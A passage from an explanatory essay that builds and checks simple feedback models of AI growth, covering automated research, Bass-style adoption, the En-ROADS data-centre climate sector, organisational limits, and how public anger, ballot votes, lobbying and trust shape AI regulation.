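This adds two terms to the core loop. Extra compute for training raises capability, and extra compute for experiments and agents speeds up research. In the weaker illustrative case, the core loop came to 0.67 after dividing by the gap left by the self-loop. Suppose now that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises output by 0.25 per cent, and that the stocks of compute grow in proportion to output. Capability has an elasticity of 0.8 to training compute, and research has an elasticity of 0.5 to the other compute. Leaving out data,

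core loop: 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

training compute: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

compute for research: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.17

The total is just over 1.03. A core loop that would fade out on its own can be part of a self-sustaining acceleration when the economy supplies more compute. The economic part is slower because firms must first earn the money, buy the chips and build the data centres. This is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration.

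Their method for combining the loops comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents an economic growth model with several research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if task automation advances fast enough.

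This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is still below the threshold, because Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already taken over all software research. Claude leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic, so full automation is still some way off, but the share was under 1 per cent six months earlier. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The six-year figure also depends on how much extra output AI produces and how much of that output goes into compute. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how strongly the economy responds to more capable AI.

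## Modelling adoption by people and firms

More capable AI raises output only when people and firms use it. The previous section's loop through the economy represented this step with a single elasticity, which leaves out the time people take to hear about a product, try it and change how they work. A model of adoption represents these delays with separate stocks and flows.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published what became the standard model of how new products spread in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It has a stock of potential users, a stock of users, and a flow that turns potential users into users. If the market contains M people and A of them already use the product,

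new users per year = (p + q × A/M) × (M − A)

The term p measures outside influence, such as advertising and news coverage. The term q measures the influence of existing users, and the equation multiplies q by A/M because potential users meet more users as the product spreads. *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q across earlier studies.

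In a market of 100 people with those values, three people a year adopt at the start, all through outside influence. Once there are 20 users, the rate is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2) × 80, or 8.5 a year. At 80 users, the effect of contact is four times as strong, but only 20 people are left to adopt, so the rate drops to 6.7. Contact therefore creates a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking pool of potential users creates a balancing one, as in the "limits to growth" archetype.

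| Year | Users | New users a year | Of which through contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 23 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 6.2 | 46 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 65 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 81 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 97 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

To find the peak, write F for A/M. The flow, as a share of the market, is then p + (q − p)F − qF², which is largest where its slope, q − p − 2qF, equals zero:

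F at the peak = (q − p) / 2q = 0.35 / 0.76 = 0.46

time of the peak = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = 2.54 / 0.41 = 6.2 years

After year 6.2 the number of users still rises, but fewer people join each year than the year before. A company that sells each user one device would see its sales fall from then on, while a company that charges a subscription could keep growing for years.

The size of the market, M, is an assumption, and early data do little to narrow it down. More than a billion people use AI, about four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A market of 2 billion people with p at 0.03 and q at 0.81 reaches a billion users in year four, and so does a market of 8 billion with p at 0.01 and q at 0.53. By year eight, the smaller market has 1.9 billion users and the larger one has 4.6 billion.

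### What the Bass model leaves out for AI

Nobody in the basic model ever stops using the product. To allow for this, suppose a fifth of users give up each year and become potential users again. Setting new users equal to lost users gives

(0.03 + 0.38F)(1 − F) = 0.2F

and F settles at 0.54 instead of 1. About 11 people still sign up every year at that point, so sign-ups stay at roughly their old peak while the number of users has stopped growing.

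The product and its price also stay the same in the basic model. AI gets better and cheaper every few months, which brings in people who had no use for last year's version. If a 1 per cent price cut enlarges the market by 0.5 per cent, halving the price enlarges it by a factor of √2, from 100 people to 141. If the price halves at the peak of new adoption, when 46 people use the product, new adoption rises from 11.1 to 14.7 people a year, so a forecast that it had peaked would be wrong. In the DNV data-centre model by Özgün and colleagues, adoption depends on price, quality of service and the existing user base, and people become willing to pay more as the services become essential to daily life.

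The Bass model's biggest omission for AI is probably depth of use. It counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who runs ten agents all day. In the table, the number of users grows from 23 to 44 between years 4 and 6. If each person's use also doubled every year, total use would grow 7.5-fold in those two years.

Actual AI use per user seems to be growing quickly. Judging by the energy figures in the section on physical limits, AI did roughly 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024, and the number of users almost certainly grew far less than that. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays per human workday has also risen, and hiring can't explain the rise because the count is relative to human work.

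People also adopt AI for one purpose at a time. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 21 per cent of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Someone in the other 79 per cent may still use it all day at work. A single adoption curve for AI therefore averages over separate curves for many different uses.

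### Counting computation instead of users

The climate simulator En-ROADS avoids the problem of depth by not counting users. Climate Interactive develops it with the MIT Sloan School of Management, mainly for workshops with policymakers and the public. Siegel, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *En-ROADS Technical Reference*, describe it as a system dynamics model that starts from conditions in 1990 and runs to 2100 in steps of an eighth of a year. They say it is not a tool for prediction.

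Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026), published on 9 July, introduced a separate sector for data centres, including those that do no AI work. Its electricity use is a product of four quantities:

electricity = population × GDP per person × computation per dollar of GDP × electricity per unit of computation

Computation per dollar has the same role as the share of users in the Bass model. It rises quickly at first and levels off as AI reaches parts of the economy where it is less useful. It rises when new firms start using AI and when existing users do more with it.

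In the baseline, according to Climate Interactive, data centres use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, an eightfold increase. Population grows to 10.2 billion, about a quarter more than today. Growth in GDP per person settles towards 1.5 per cent a year, which would triple it over 74 years. Together, these would raise total GDP by a factor of about 3.7, so data-centre electricity use per dollar of GDP only has to roughly double by 2100 to produce the eightfold increase.

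That is slow compared with other current forecasts. The IEA expects a near-doubling by 2030, and DNV's latest forecast reaches nearly the En-ROADS level forty years sooner.

### The five loops in En-ROADS

In the first reinforcing loop, R1, firms and the public discover new applications as they use more computation, and use spreads to other parts of the economy such as medicine or transport. This resembles contact between users in the Bass model, except that R1 depends on cumulative use. Because a cumulative total never falls, the loop can slow but can't reverse if firms try AI and give it up.

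In R2, experience makes computation cheaper, so customers buy more of it. The size of the increase depends on an elasticity that users of the simulator can change.

The balancing loop B1 concerns the cost of infrastructure. Building and running capacity costs money, which restrains growth, but experience lowers the cost and so weakens the restraint. Only the restraint is balancing. If more capacity lowers cost and lower cost raises capacity, the loop has two negative links and is reinforcing by the usual rule. The learning that people associate with B1 works through R2.

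The B2 loop lowers the electricity needed for each unit of computation, following a learning curve like the one for chip prices. Climate Interactive explains that the curve covers new data centres, hardware and algorithms together, and that the user can set its steepness. The loop restrains electricity use but not computation, because cheaper energy feeds back into R2.

R3 runs through the whole economy. AI raises productivity, output grows, and a larger economy uses more of everything, including computation. Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI research has the same kind of loop through output, but in En-ROADS the user sets the maximum boost and its delay. The boost is zero by default, so only the other four loops operate in the baseline.

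Climate Interactive gives two reasons for the zero setting. Its GDP projections already reflect past productivity growth, including the contribution of computing, and estimates of any additional boost from AI vary widely, from a rise of 0.7 per cent in American GDP over ten years, in an MIT study, to McKinsey's figure of $17.1 trillion to $26.6 trillion a year worldwide. Leaving the loop off is defensible for a baseline, but nobody's central estimate is zero. The setting can't go below zero, so a user who thinks AI could damage the economy has to lower general economic growth instead.

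### Why the starting value is so high

A Climate Interactive explainer puts data centres' electricity use at 810 TWh in 2026 and quotes the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025. Use would have to grow by 67 per cent in a year to reach the 2026 figure. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17 per cent for 2025, and another year at that rate would bring the total to about 570 TWh.

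The documentation doesn't explain the gap. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* describes how experience and cost drive demand, and its calibration chapter lists the IEA (2025 and 2026), DNV (2025) and Deloitte (2024) as the data-centre sources. Deloitte's numbers are higher than the IEA's, but not high enough to explain the gap.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
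| IEA, latest estimate | 485 TWh | – | Data centres |
| Deloitte, forecast | 536 TWh | 681 TWh | Data centres |
| IEA, older forecast | – | Just over 800 TWh | Data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies |
| En-ROADS baseline | – | About 810 TWh | Data centres |

The closest match is an older IEA forecast, quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). It put data centre electricity use in 2026, including cryptocurrency mining, at 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case just over 800. The trade publication Power Technology puts that base case at 2.4 per cent of world electricity demand, and En-ROADS has data centres at 2.5 per cent. Climate Interactive knew the forecast, because an earlier help page quoted its upper figure, but the current list of sources omits it, so the match may be a coincidence.

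Another possible explanation is that En-ROADS calculates most of its values from 1990 onwards instead of reading them from data. A calculated curve fitted to several long-range projections can be too high in a particular year, especially when the projections disagree. Both explanations could be true, and only Climate Interactive could confirm whether they are.

Either way, the starting value looks too high by about 40 per cent. The emissions also look too high. En-ROADS has data centres emitting roughly 0.4 gigatonnes of CO2 in 2026, while MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) puts their share at about 0.5 per cent of CO2 from energy in 2024, or roughly 0.2 gigatonnes. This matters for anyone who uses the simulator to study the next few years, but less for warming in 2100, where data centres have a small effect even with the high figure.

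### Direct warming and the rebound effect

According to MIT Sloan, AI's own emissions add perhaps 0.1°C to warming by 2100. Walsh's *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* gives three reasons the figure is so low: the rest of the economy emits far more, renewable energy is making electricity cleaner, and AI is becoming more efficient.

Even the baseline figure of 0.1°C seems high. Emissions from data centres rise to just over 1.25 gigatonnes a year by 2100. If they were that high every year from 2026, they would total about 94 gigatonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 94 gigatonnes would add about 0.04°C. The published figure may be rounded up, or it may include effects other than CO2.

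The baseline also relies on a cleaner grid. Electricity use grows eightfold while emissions triple, so the CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour has to fall by about 60 per cent, a decline that Climate Interactive's explainer describes as slight.

In one test, AI's energy intensity drops fourfold but warming hardly changes. MIT Sloan attributes this to the direct rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use more of it and cancel some of the saving. The size of this effect depends on what kind of efficiency improves.

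In the earlier cost example, electricity made up a tenth of the cost of a computation. Here we also assume that a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by about 1 per cent.

| Source of the fourfold gain | Cost of a computation | Computation bought | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips do the same work with a quarter of the power | 92.5% of before | 108% | 27% |
| Chips do four times the work at the same price and power | 25% of before | 400% | 100% |

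When chips use less power but do no more work, the price falls too little to raise demand much, so nearly all of the electricity saving remains. When each chip does more work, the hardware cost of computing falls too, and the extra demand cancels the saving completely. If demand responded more strongly than this, electricity use would rise.

En-ROADS has separate settings for energy intensity and infrastructure cost, so changing only the energy setting is closer to the first row. Unless electricity is a much larger part of the cost in En-ROADS than in this example, the test must change so little mainly because there was little warming to prevent, not because of the rebound. An efficiency gain that removed all of AI's emissions would prevent at most about 0.1°C of warming.

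### The climate effect of faster growth

The new sector is based on *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), by John Sterman, who directs the MIT System Dynamics Group, and Jennifer Turliuk of Koru Labs. The paper separates the direct rebound from an indirect one, in which AI makes people and firms richer and they spend the money on goods and travel that are unrelated to AI but still produce emissions. The conference version argues that both rebounds are likely to be large, because AI is a general-purpose technology in its infancy.

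With R3 turned on to include the indirect effect, En-ROADS projects that warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually raises world output by 25 per cent, three times the direct effect. Data centres account for just over 3 per cent of final energy use in 2100, so most of the additional emissions come from elsewhere in the economy.

A 25 per cent boost over 74 years adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating research can lead to explosive growth within years, which is far outside the range that MIT Sloan reports testing. At that speed, it would also be hard to defend the assumption that energy use follows output much as it does today.

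AI could also reduce emissions by helping to run power grids or develop new energy technologies. Sterman and Turliuk object that AI's emissions come before the reductions. Suppose AI adds one gigatonne of CO2 a year for ten years and then prevents one gigatonne a year for the next ten. Its cumulative emissions return to zero in year 20, but until then the atmosphere holds extra CO2, peaking at ten gigatonnes in year 10. Ice that melts in the meantime doesn't come back. Sterman and Turliuk call the extra CO2 a "carbon debt".

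The climate benefit of a new technology also depends on what it displaces. Walsh describes a test in which AI's ideas cut the cost of new nuclear plants in half. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also replaced renewables that would otherwise have been built, and the benefit to the climate was negligible. En-ROADS doesn't calculate how likely AI is to produce such ideas. Users have to assume the breakthrough before the simulator can calculate its effects, so En-ROADS is better at testing claims about AI's benefits than at estimating those benefits.

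### Do organisations or capabilities set the pace?

En-ROADS doesn't model firms, so it can't show why a firm with access to capable AI might take years to use it well. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. Their claim is about what happens between a model's release and its effects on society.

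A small model can show how a delay in adoption differs from a limited capacity for change. Suppose AI becomes able to do another 10 per cent of a firm's tasks each year. One firm adopts AI with a delay, closing the gap between the share of tasks AI could do and the share it actually does at a continuous rate of a quarter a year. Another can reorganise only 3 per cent of its tasks a year, however good AI gets. The table gives the share of tasks each firm has handed to AI after five years.

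| | Firm with a delay | Firm with limited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 21% | 15% |
| Capability grows twice as fast | 43% | 15% |
| The firm changes twice as fast | 32% | 30% |

Both firms lag well behind what AI can do, and an observer might conclude that organisation is holding both back. But faster progress in AI doubles adoption at the firm with a delay and makes no difference at the firm with limited capacity. Evidence that adoption is slow therefore doesn't settle the argument, because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position holds only if most organisations resemble the firm with limited capacity.

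The urge to deploy AI can use up the resources needed to make it work. *The Capability-Friction Dynamics* (Najafabadi, Luna-Reyes and DePaula, 2026) presents a causal loop diagram of this problem in the public sector. Political urgency leads agencies to launch AI systems before they have sorted out their data and taught people to understand it. The systems then clash with older ones and produce biased results, and public trust falls. The diagram has no equations, but a rough set would be easy to write.

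An agency has ten staff, and each launch takes two staff-years. If everyone works on launches and nobody looks after the data, half of the running systems fail each year. Alternatively, the staff spend the first year cleaning up the data and launch nothing. After that, each running system needs a quarter of one person's time, and only a tenth fail each year. With S for the number of running systems,

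rushed: dS/dt = 5 − 0.5S

prepared, after the first year: dS/dt = (10 − 0.25S)/2 − 0.1S

| Year | Rushed | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 19.3 |

The rushed agency is ahead for almost three years, which is long enough for someone to win an election or a promotion. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how often neglected systems fail. If AI agents could clean up the data themselves, the advantage of preparing would shrink, and better AI would directly raise the agency's capacity for change.

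The best evidence that organisations can adopt AI quickly is that Anthropic and OpenAI rapidly handed research work to it in 2026, without needing years to reorganise. But adoption is about as easy at these companies as anywhere, because their staff understand the technology, their work is mostly software, and they have few old systems to fit around. Even so, human attention is often the bottleneck there.

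Other sources provide less data. Deloitte reported in its forecast for 2025 that firms had mostly been running pilots and experiments. DNV's June *Chart of the month* (2026) forecasts that difficulties in integrating AI will slow its uptake outside the sectors that suit it best, as will shortages of computing power and energy. DNV expects data centres' energy use to grow fourfold by 2040, with growth changing from exponential to steep but roughly linear. Because DNV built organisational limits into this forecast, it can't serve as evidence for them.

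Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This complicates their case. If a law firm uses AI to search documents but not to advise clients, the reason may be that lawyers are slow to change, or that AI still gives worse advice than they do. In the second case, capability would be limiting adoption, and a better model would speed it up.

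Data on individual tasks could show whether capability or organisations set the pace of adoption. If capability sets the pace, use of AI for a task should climb soon after the release of the first model that does it well. If organisations set the pace, use should rise at about the same rate before and after each new release. The answer also matters for investment, because lenders who expect use to keep up with capability will cut funding when revenue falls short.

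## Modelling regulation and public opposition

AI's growth can also slow because voters object to it or governments restrict it. Few simulations calculate that reaction, and most either leave governments out or let the modeller set a policy by hand. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo and colleagues, centres on a feedback loop in which AI's growth harms the public, the harm causes anger, and the anger leads to regulation that slows the growth.

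### From harm to regulation

The original brief, in *AI Safety Camp 11*, was to map paths towards an international treaty pausing AI development, without assuming that a treaty was the best option. The finished simulation also covers domestic rules and has three layers. Reality contains the technology and the market, Perception contains present harms and expected future ones, and Response contains the politics that turns concern into regulation. Regulation then affects Reality.

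Four loops connect the layers:

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability | Each advance gives developers better tools and attracts investment, which leads to further advances |
| Safety research | More capable AI helps researchers to control AI, but also gives them more to control |
| Grievance | Loss of control and costs to society anger the public, and the resulting regulation limits capability |
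| Influence | Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it |

The team describes safety research as a balancing loop, which is true for danger, but for capability the loop is reinforcing. Better safety research means less loss of control, which leads to less grievance, less regulation and faster growth in capability. This implies that successful safety research would remove some of the pressure for a pause.

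To limit the model's growth, the team included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of their "causal stories", plain-English accounts of how one thing leads to another. Each story had to be about governance that limits capability and be supported by research. The team expanded a variable into its own model only if it was important to the system's behaviour, its output conflicted with known real-world patterns, and fixing the conflict required new inputs. A variable like grievance is hard to compare with real-world patterns because nobody records it on the team's scale.

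The model measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across intellectual work). The team says many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that point. A familiar objection to such scales is that they give vague ideas false precision. They also involve an unstated assumption about distances, because an equation that adds 0.1 to capability treats the step from 0.2 to 0.3 as equal to the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

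The team also turns separate incidents into a continuous incident rate, which can change the result. Suppose a serious incident happens every two years and adds 1 unit of public anger, half of which fades each year. Legislators act only while anger exceeds 0.9. With separate incidents, anger soon peaks at 1.33 after each incident and stays above 0.9 for nearly seven months. With a continuous rate of half an incident a year, anger settles at 0.72 and legislators never act.

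Even with separate incidents, a legislature that needs a year to respond would miss the seven-month window. The team's main finding is that the path from an incident to a law has many steps, each of which loses some of the pressure and takes time. If four steps each pass on 70 per cent of the pressure, only 24 per cent arrives. If the public overreacts, so that one step passes on 140 per cent instead, 48 per cent arrives. The team therefore looks for steps that can amplify the pressure and for ways to shorten the path. They think a transparency bill that looks too weak to matter could be important if it cuts the government's response time.

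### How fast regulation has to respond

The team also built a much smaller model with two stocks, capacity and a limiter, which stands for whatever holds capacity back. They report that the outcome depends on the rate at which the gap between the two stocks adds to the limiter, divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. Capacity levels off if this ratio is above 1, grows linearly if it is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if it is below 1.

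They report this behaviour in words. A simple pair of equations that reproduces it, though the team may have written theirs differently, is

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

where C is capacity, L is the limiter, and C − L is the part of capacity that nothing yet restrains. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate of change of the gap, G:

dG/dt = (a − b)G

So the gap shrinks if b is larger than a and grows if b is smaller. When it shrinks, capacity ends at

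final capacity = starting capacity + a × starting gap / (b − a)

With capacity starting at 1, the limiter at 0, a at 0.5 and b at 0.75, that is 1 + 0.5/0.25 = 3.

| Response, b | Capacity in year 5 | Capacity in year 10 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Levels off at 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Gains 0.5 a year |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 23.4 | Grows exponentially |
| 0 | 12.2 | 148 | Grows exponentially |

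The equations also fit the team's statement that everything else changes only the scale of the graph. Doubling both a and b makes the same events happen in half the time, and doubling the starting capacity doubles the final level.

Even with a ratio above 1, capacity can grow a lot before it stops. It doubles at a ratio of 2 and grows elevenfold at 1.1. If the ratio is only slightly above 1, a government might stop the growth too late to prevent the harms it was worried about.

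### Adding a delay

In those equations, the limiter responds to the gap at once. Real lawmakers respond to the gap as they perceive it, which takes time to catch up. The following extension goes beyond the team's result by adding a perceived gap, P, that follows the real one with an average delay of T years:

dG/dt = aG − bP

dP/dt = (G − P)/T

A pair of linear equations settles down only if two conditions hold. First, the effects of the two quantities on themselves, a and −1/T, must add up to less than zero, so a × T must be less than 1. Second, the product of those two effects, minus the product of the two quantities' effects on each other, must be positive. Here the difference is (b − a)/T, so b must again be larger than a.

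When a is 0.5, the delay must therefore be shorter than two years. The table keeps b at 0.75, which stopped growth at 3 without a delay.

| Average delay | What capacity does |
|---|---|
| None | Rises to 3 and stays there |
| 1 year | Peaks at 3.4 in year 6, then settles at 3 |
| 2 years | Swings between about 0.5 and 5.5 for ever |
| 3 years | Reaches 9.5 in year 9 and falls to zero around year 15 |

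In the last row, lawmakers do too little while capacity grows quickly, then keep tightening restrictions after the gap has closed because their information is old. The fall to zero is an artefact, since a moratorium stops new data centres but doesn't dismantle existing ones. The peak of 9.5 is more serious because it comes before the limiter overtakes capacity.

Once the swings have begun, a stronger response doesn't slow their growth, because the growth rate, (a − 1/T)/2, doesn't depend on b. If every law took exactly the same time, instead of some taking less and some more, a stronger response would reduce the longest tolerable delay from about 1.5 years with b at 0.75 to under 11 months with b at 1.5.

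When a is 0.5, unrestrained capacity doubles every 1.4 years, so the two-year limit on the delay is about 1.4 doubling times. The limit is the same number of doubling times for any a. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If capability grew that fast, the delay would have to stay below 11 months.

### Data centres on the ballot

The 2026 votes on American data centres show opposition turning into rules. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 ballot measures decided by 13 November went in favour of limiting data centres. Most were decided on election day, 3 November, when data centres lost 40 of 41 votes, 21 of them in Ohio. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Edgewater, Florida, voted for a ban in its city charter,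 and that Piqua, Ohio, recalled its mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a planned Meta data centre.

The near-unanimous results exaggerate the opposition somewhat, because campaigners tend to petition where they expect to win. In a broader exit poll by NBC News, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Ruddock (2026) cautions in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that statewide and national victories rarely depend on a single issue.

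Some Ohio towns voted on data centres before anyone had proposed one there, because they had seen what happened to neighbouring towns. The AI Safety Camp team was looking for this sort of amplification, in which the response spreads to places that have not been harmed. In a simulation, towns would influence each other as users do in the Bass model.

But the voters' grievance differs from the concern of pause advocates. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In the team's terms, these are costs to society, and loss of control plays little part. If developers paid for their own power and cleaned up their sites, this anger could fade while capability kept growing. A model that combines both kinds of harm in one stock of grievance can't show this outcome.

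The response has been quick by the standards of the delay condition:

| Place | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clarksville, Arkansas | The council approved bonds for a data centre in July | Residents forced a referendum, set for 1 December |
| Texas | The governor told the state regulator to halt data centre permits on 21 September | The legislative session that could pass lasting rules ends in mid-2027 |
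| Georgia | Democrats won two seats on the commission that oversees utilities in 2025 | They won a third, and control, in November 2026 |

In Clarksville, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on up to $50 billion of bonds for a data centre, and another 425 were enough for a second measure worth up to $5 billion. The votes concern only the financing, so the data centre could still go ahead if the bonds fail. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Georgia and Maine have also elected governors who want to pause construction.

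These steps take months, well under two years. The full delay is longer because people also need time to notice the harm, and a rule on new projects affects capacity only gradually. In the two-stock investment model, with 100 units in use and 87 on order, capacity would still rise by 13 per cent in the 16 months after a complete stop to new orders, as firms finished projects they had already begun.

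Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. Developers would not lose all of it, since some can build elsewhere. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulation often displaces harm instead of eliminating it, and that the effects of regulation are hard to evaluate because they are delayed and indirect.

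If half of that 45 per cent moves to other states or countries, developers lose 22.5 per cent of the planned capacity. They could make up for that loss with less than three months of algorithmic progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Making up for the full 45 per cent would take between six and seven months. The actual times would be longer because researchers need compute to find better algorithms, but local votes limit construction much more directly than they limit capability.

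National governments could restrict capability itself, but they face the same displacement problem on a larger scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats backlash, accidents, regulation and deliberate slowdown as a coupled system that could delay the development of superintelligence. It also points out that a country acting alone would face pressure from economic and military competition.

### Lobbying and activism

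In the AI Safety Camp model, faster industry growth makes the economy more dependent on AI, that dependence funds lobbying against a pause, and the resulting weaker regulation allows more growth. The strength of this reinforcing loop depends on the dominant story about AI. When politicians talk mainly about competition with rival countries, safety gets less priority. Companies can also weaken the case for binding rules by making voluntary commitments with low standards that they report on themselves, or by narrowing "safety" to mean low-stakes problems. A visible scandal can disrupt these dynamics.

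The capacity-and-limiter equations can include lobbying if the response weakens as capacity grows. One way to write this is

b = 0.75 / (1 + kC)

where k is the strength of lobbying per unit of capacity. The table leaves out the delay and keeps a at 0.5.

| Lobbying, k | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 13.5 |

In the middle row, regulation still closes the gap, but at a higher level. In the last row, the gap narrows until capacity reaches 5, when lobbying has reduced b to the same value as a, and then widens again without ever having closed. Between years 10 and 20, capacity grows by less than 4 per cent a year, so a regulator could easily believe the policy was working.

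Lobbyists can also weaken existing rules. If 5 per cent of the limiter disappears each year through repeals and loopholes, capacity no longer levels off, even if b does not weaken. It reaches 7.7 rather than 3 in year 20 and keeps growing by about 7 per cent a year. A larger b would slow that growth but could not stop it.

The elections of 2026 provide mixed evidence on how strong the lobbying loop is. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, lost nine of the twelve competitive general election races with results by 4 November. Her figures combine the two industries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, but Democrats won widely that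 year, so some of those Republicans would have lost anyway.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the midterm primaries. Investors and executives from the AI industry fund Leading the Future, while Public First welcomed the defeat of the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts". The networks spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. He lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

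If he is right, heavy lobbying also draws attention to what it is meant to protect, which adds a balancing loop to the reinforcing one. Sledge reports that the super PACs changed tactics in response to the backlash. Quieter influence could avoid the balancing loop, so the election losses are weak evidence of how well private lobbying works.

Activists have far less money. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause, costs around £100,000 a year to run. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would more than triple each year, faster than most measures of AI growth. But one year covers fewer than two doublings, and small groups often grow quickly at first.

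The group expects more because, it argues, public concern follows a bell curve and people become active once their concern passes a threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, about 2 per cent of people are past it. If average concern then rises by one standard deviation, the share rises to 16 per cent. So a modest change in opinion could produce a large movement, if concern keeps rising with capability. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, argue that such a movement could make efforts to govern AI more likely to succeed. In the model, the movement would raise b or shorten T.

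### Trust and the case for regulation as a stimulus

Public anger may not keep building after a controversy. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, ask when trust in governments' use of AI recovers from a shock and when it collapses. Their model follows many people who influence one another through a network. For a single representative person it reduces to

next T = wT + (1 − w)T₀ + rS

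next S = u + mS + sT

T is trust and S is the intensity of controversy. The weight w measures how much trust carries over rather than returning to its starting value T₀, and m measures how much controversy carries over through memory and by setting off more controversy. The effect of controversy on trust is r, the effect of trust on controversy is s, and u is a constant supply of new controversy.

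T₀ and u set the levels at which trust and controversy settle, but whether a disturbance fades depends only on w, m, r and s. Lai and colleagues therefore conclude that a highly trusted system may be fragile and a distrusted one stable. They add that stability is not evidence of fairness.

Whether disturbances fade depends heavily on the sign of s, the effect of trust on controversy. The paper assumes s is never negative, arguing that trust can increase controversy because people react more strongly when a system they relied on fails. With w at 0.6, m at 0.8 and a negative r, meaning that controversy lowers trust, disturbances fade if the product of r and s, ignoring signs, is below 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. If distrust increases controversy instead, s is also negative and the limit drops to (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08. The paper calls the sign of s a modelling choice, so anyone applying the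 result to a real government would have to measure s first.

Regulation doesn't appear in those equations, but people who favour it sometimes argue that it would raise trust and so help AI to spread. In the Bass model, that would require the rules to keep enough users to outweigh any loss of appeal to new ones. With a fifth of users giving up each year, adoption settled at 54 per cent of the market. If safety rules halve the number who give up, but also make products less attractive and so cut the effect of contact between users by a quarter, adoption settles at 70 per cent. If the rules make products less attractive by the same amount but don't reduce the number who give up, it settles at 43 per cent.

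It is hard to tell from polls whether people would use AI more once it is regulated. *From AGI to ASI* cites research in which the public strongly supports regulation even when the question presents it as slowing AI's benefits. People who answer that way may only be willing to give up some benefits for safety. If regulation did lead them to use AI more, the extra revenue would pay for more compute, and a rule meant to restrain AI could speed its growth.

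## Setting the numbers and testing the model

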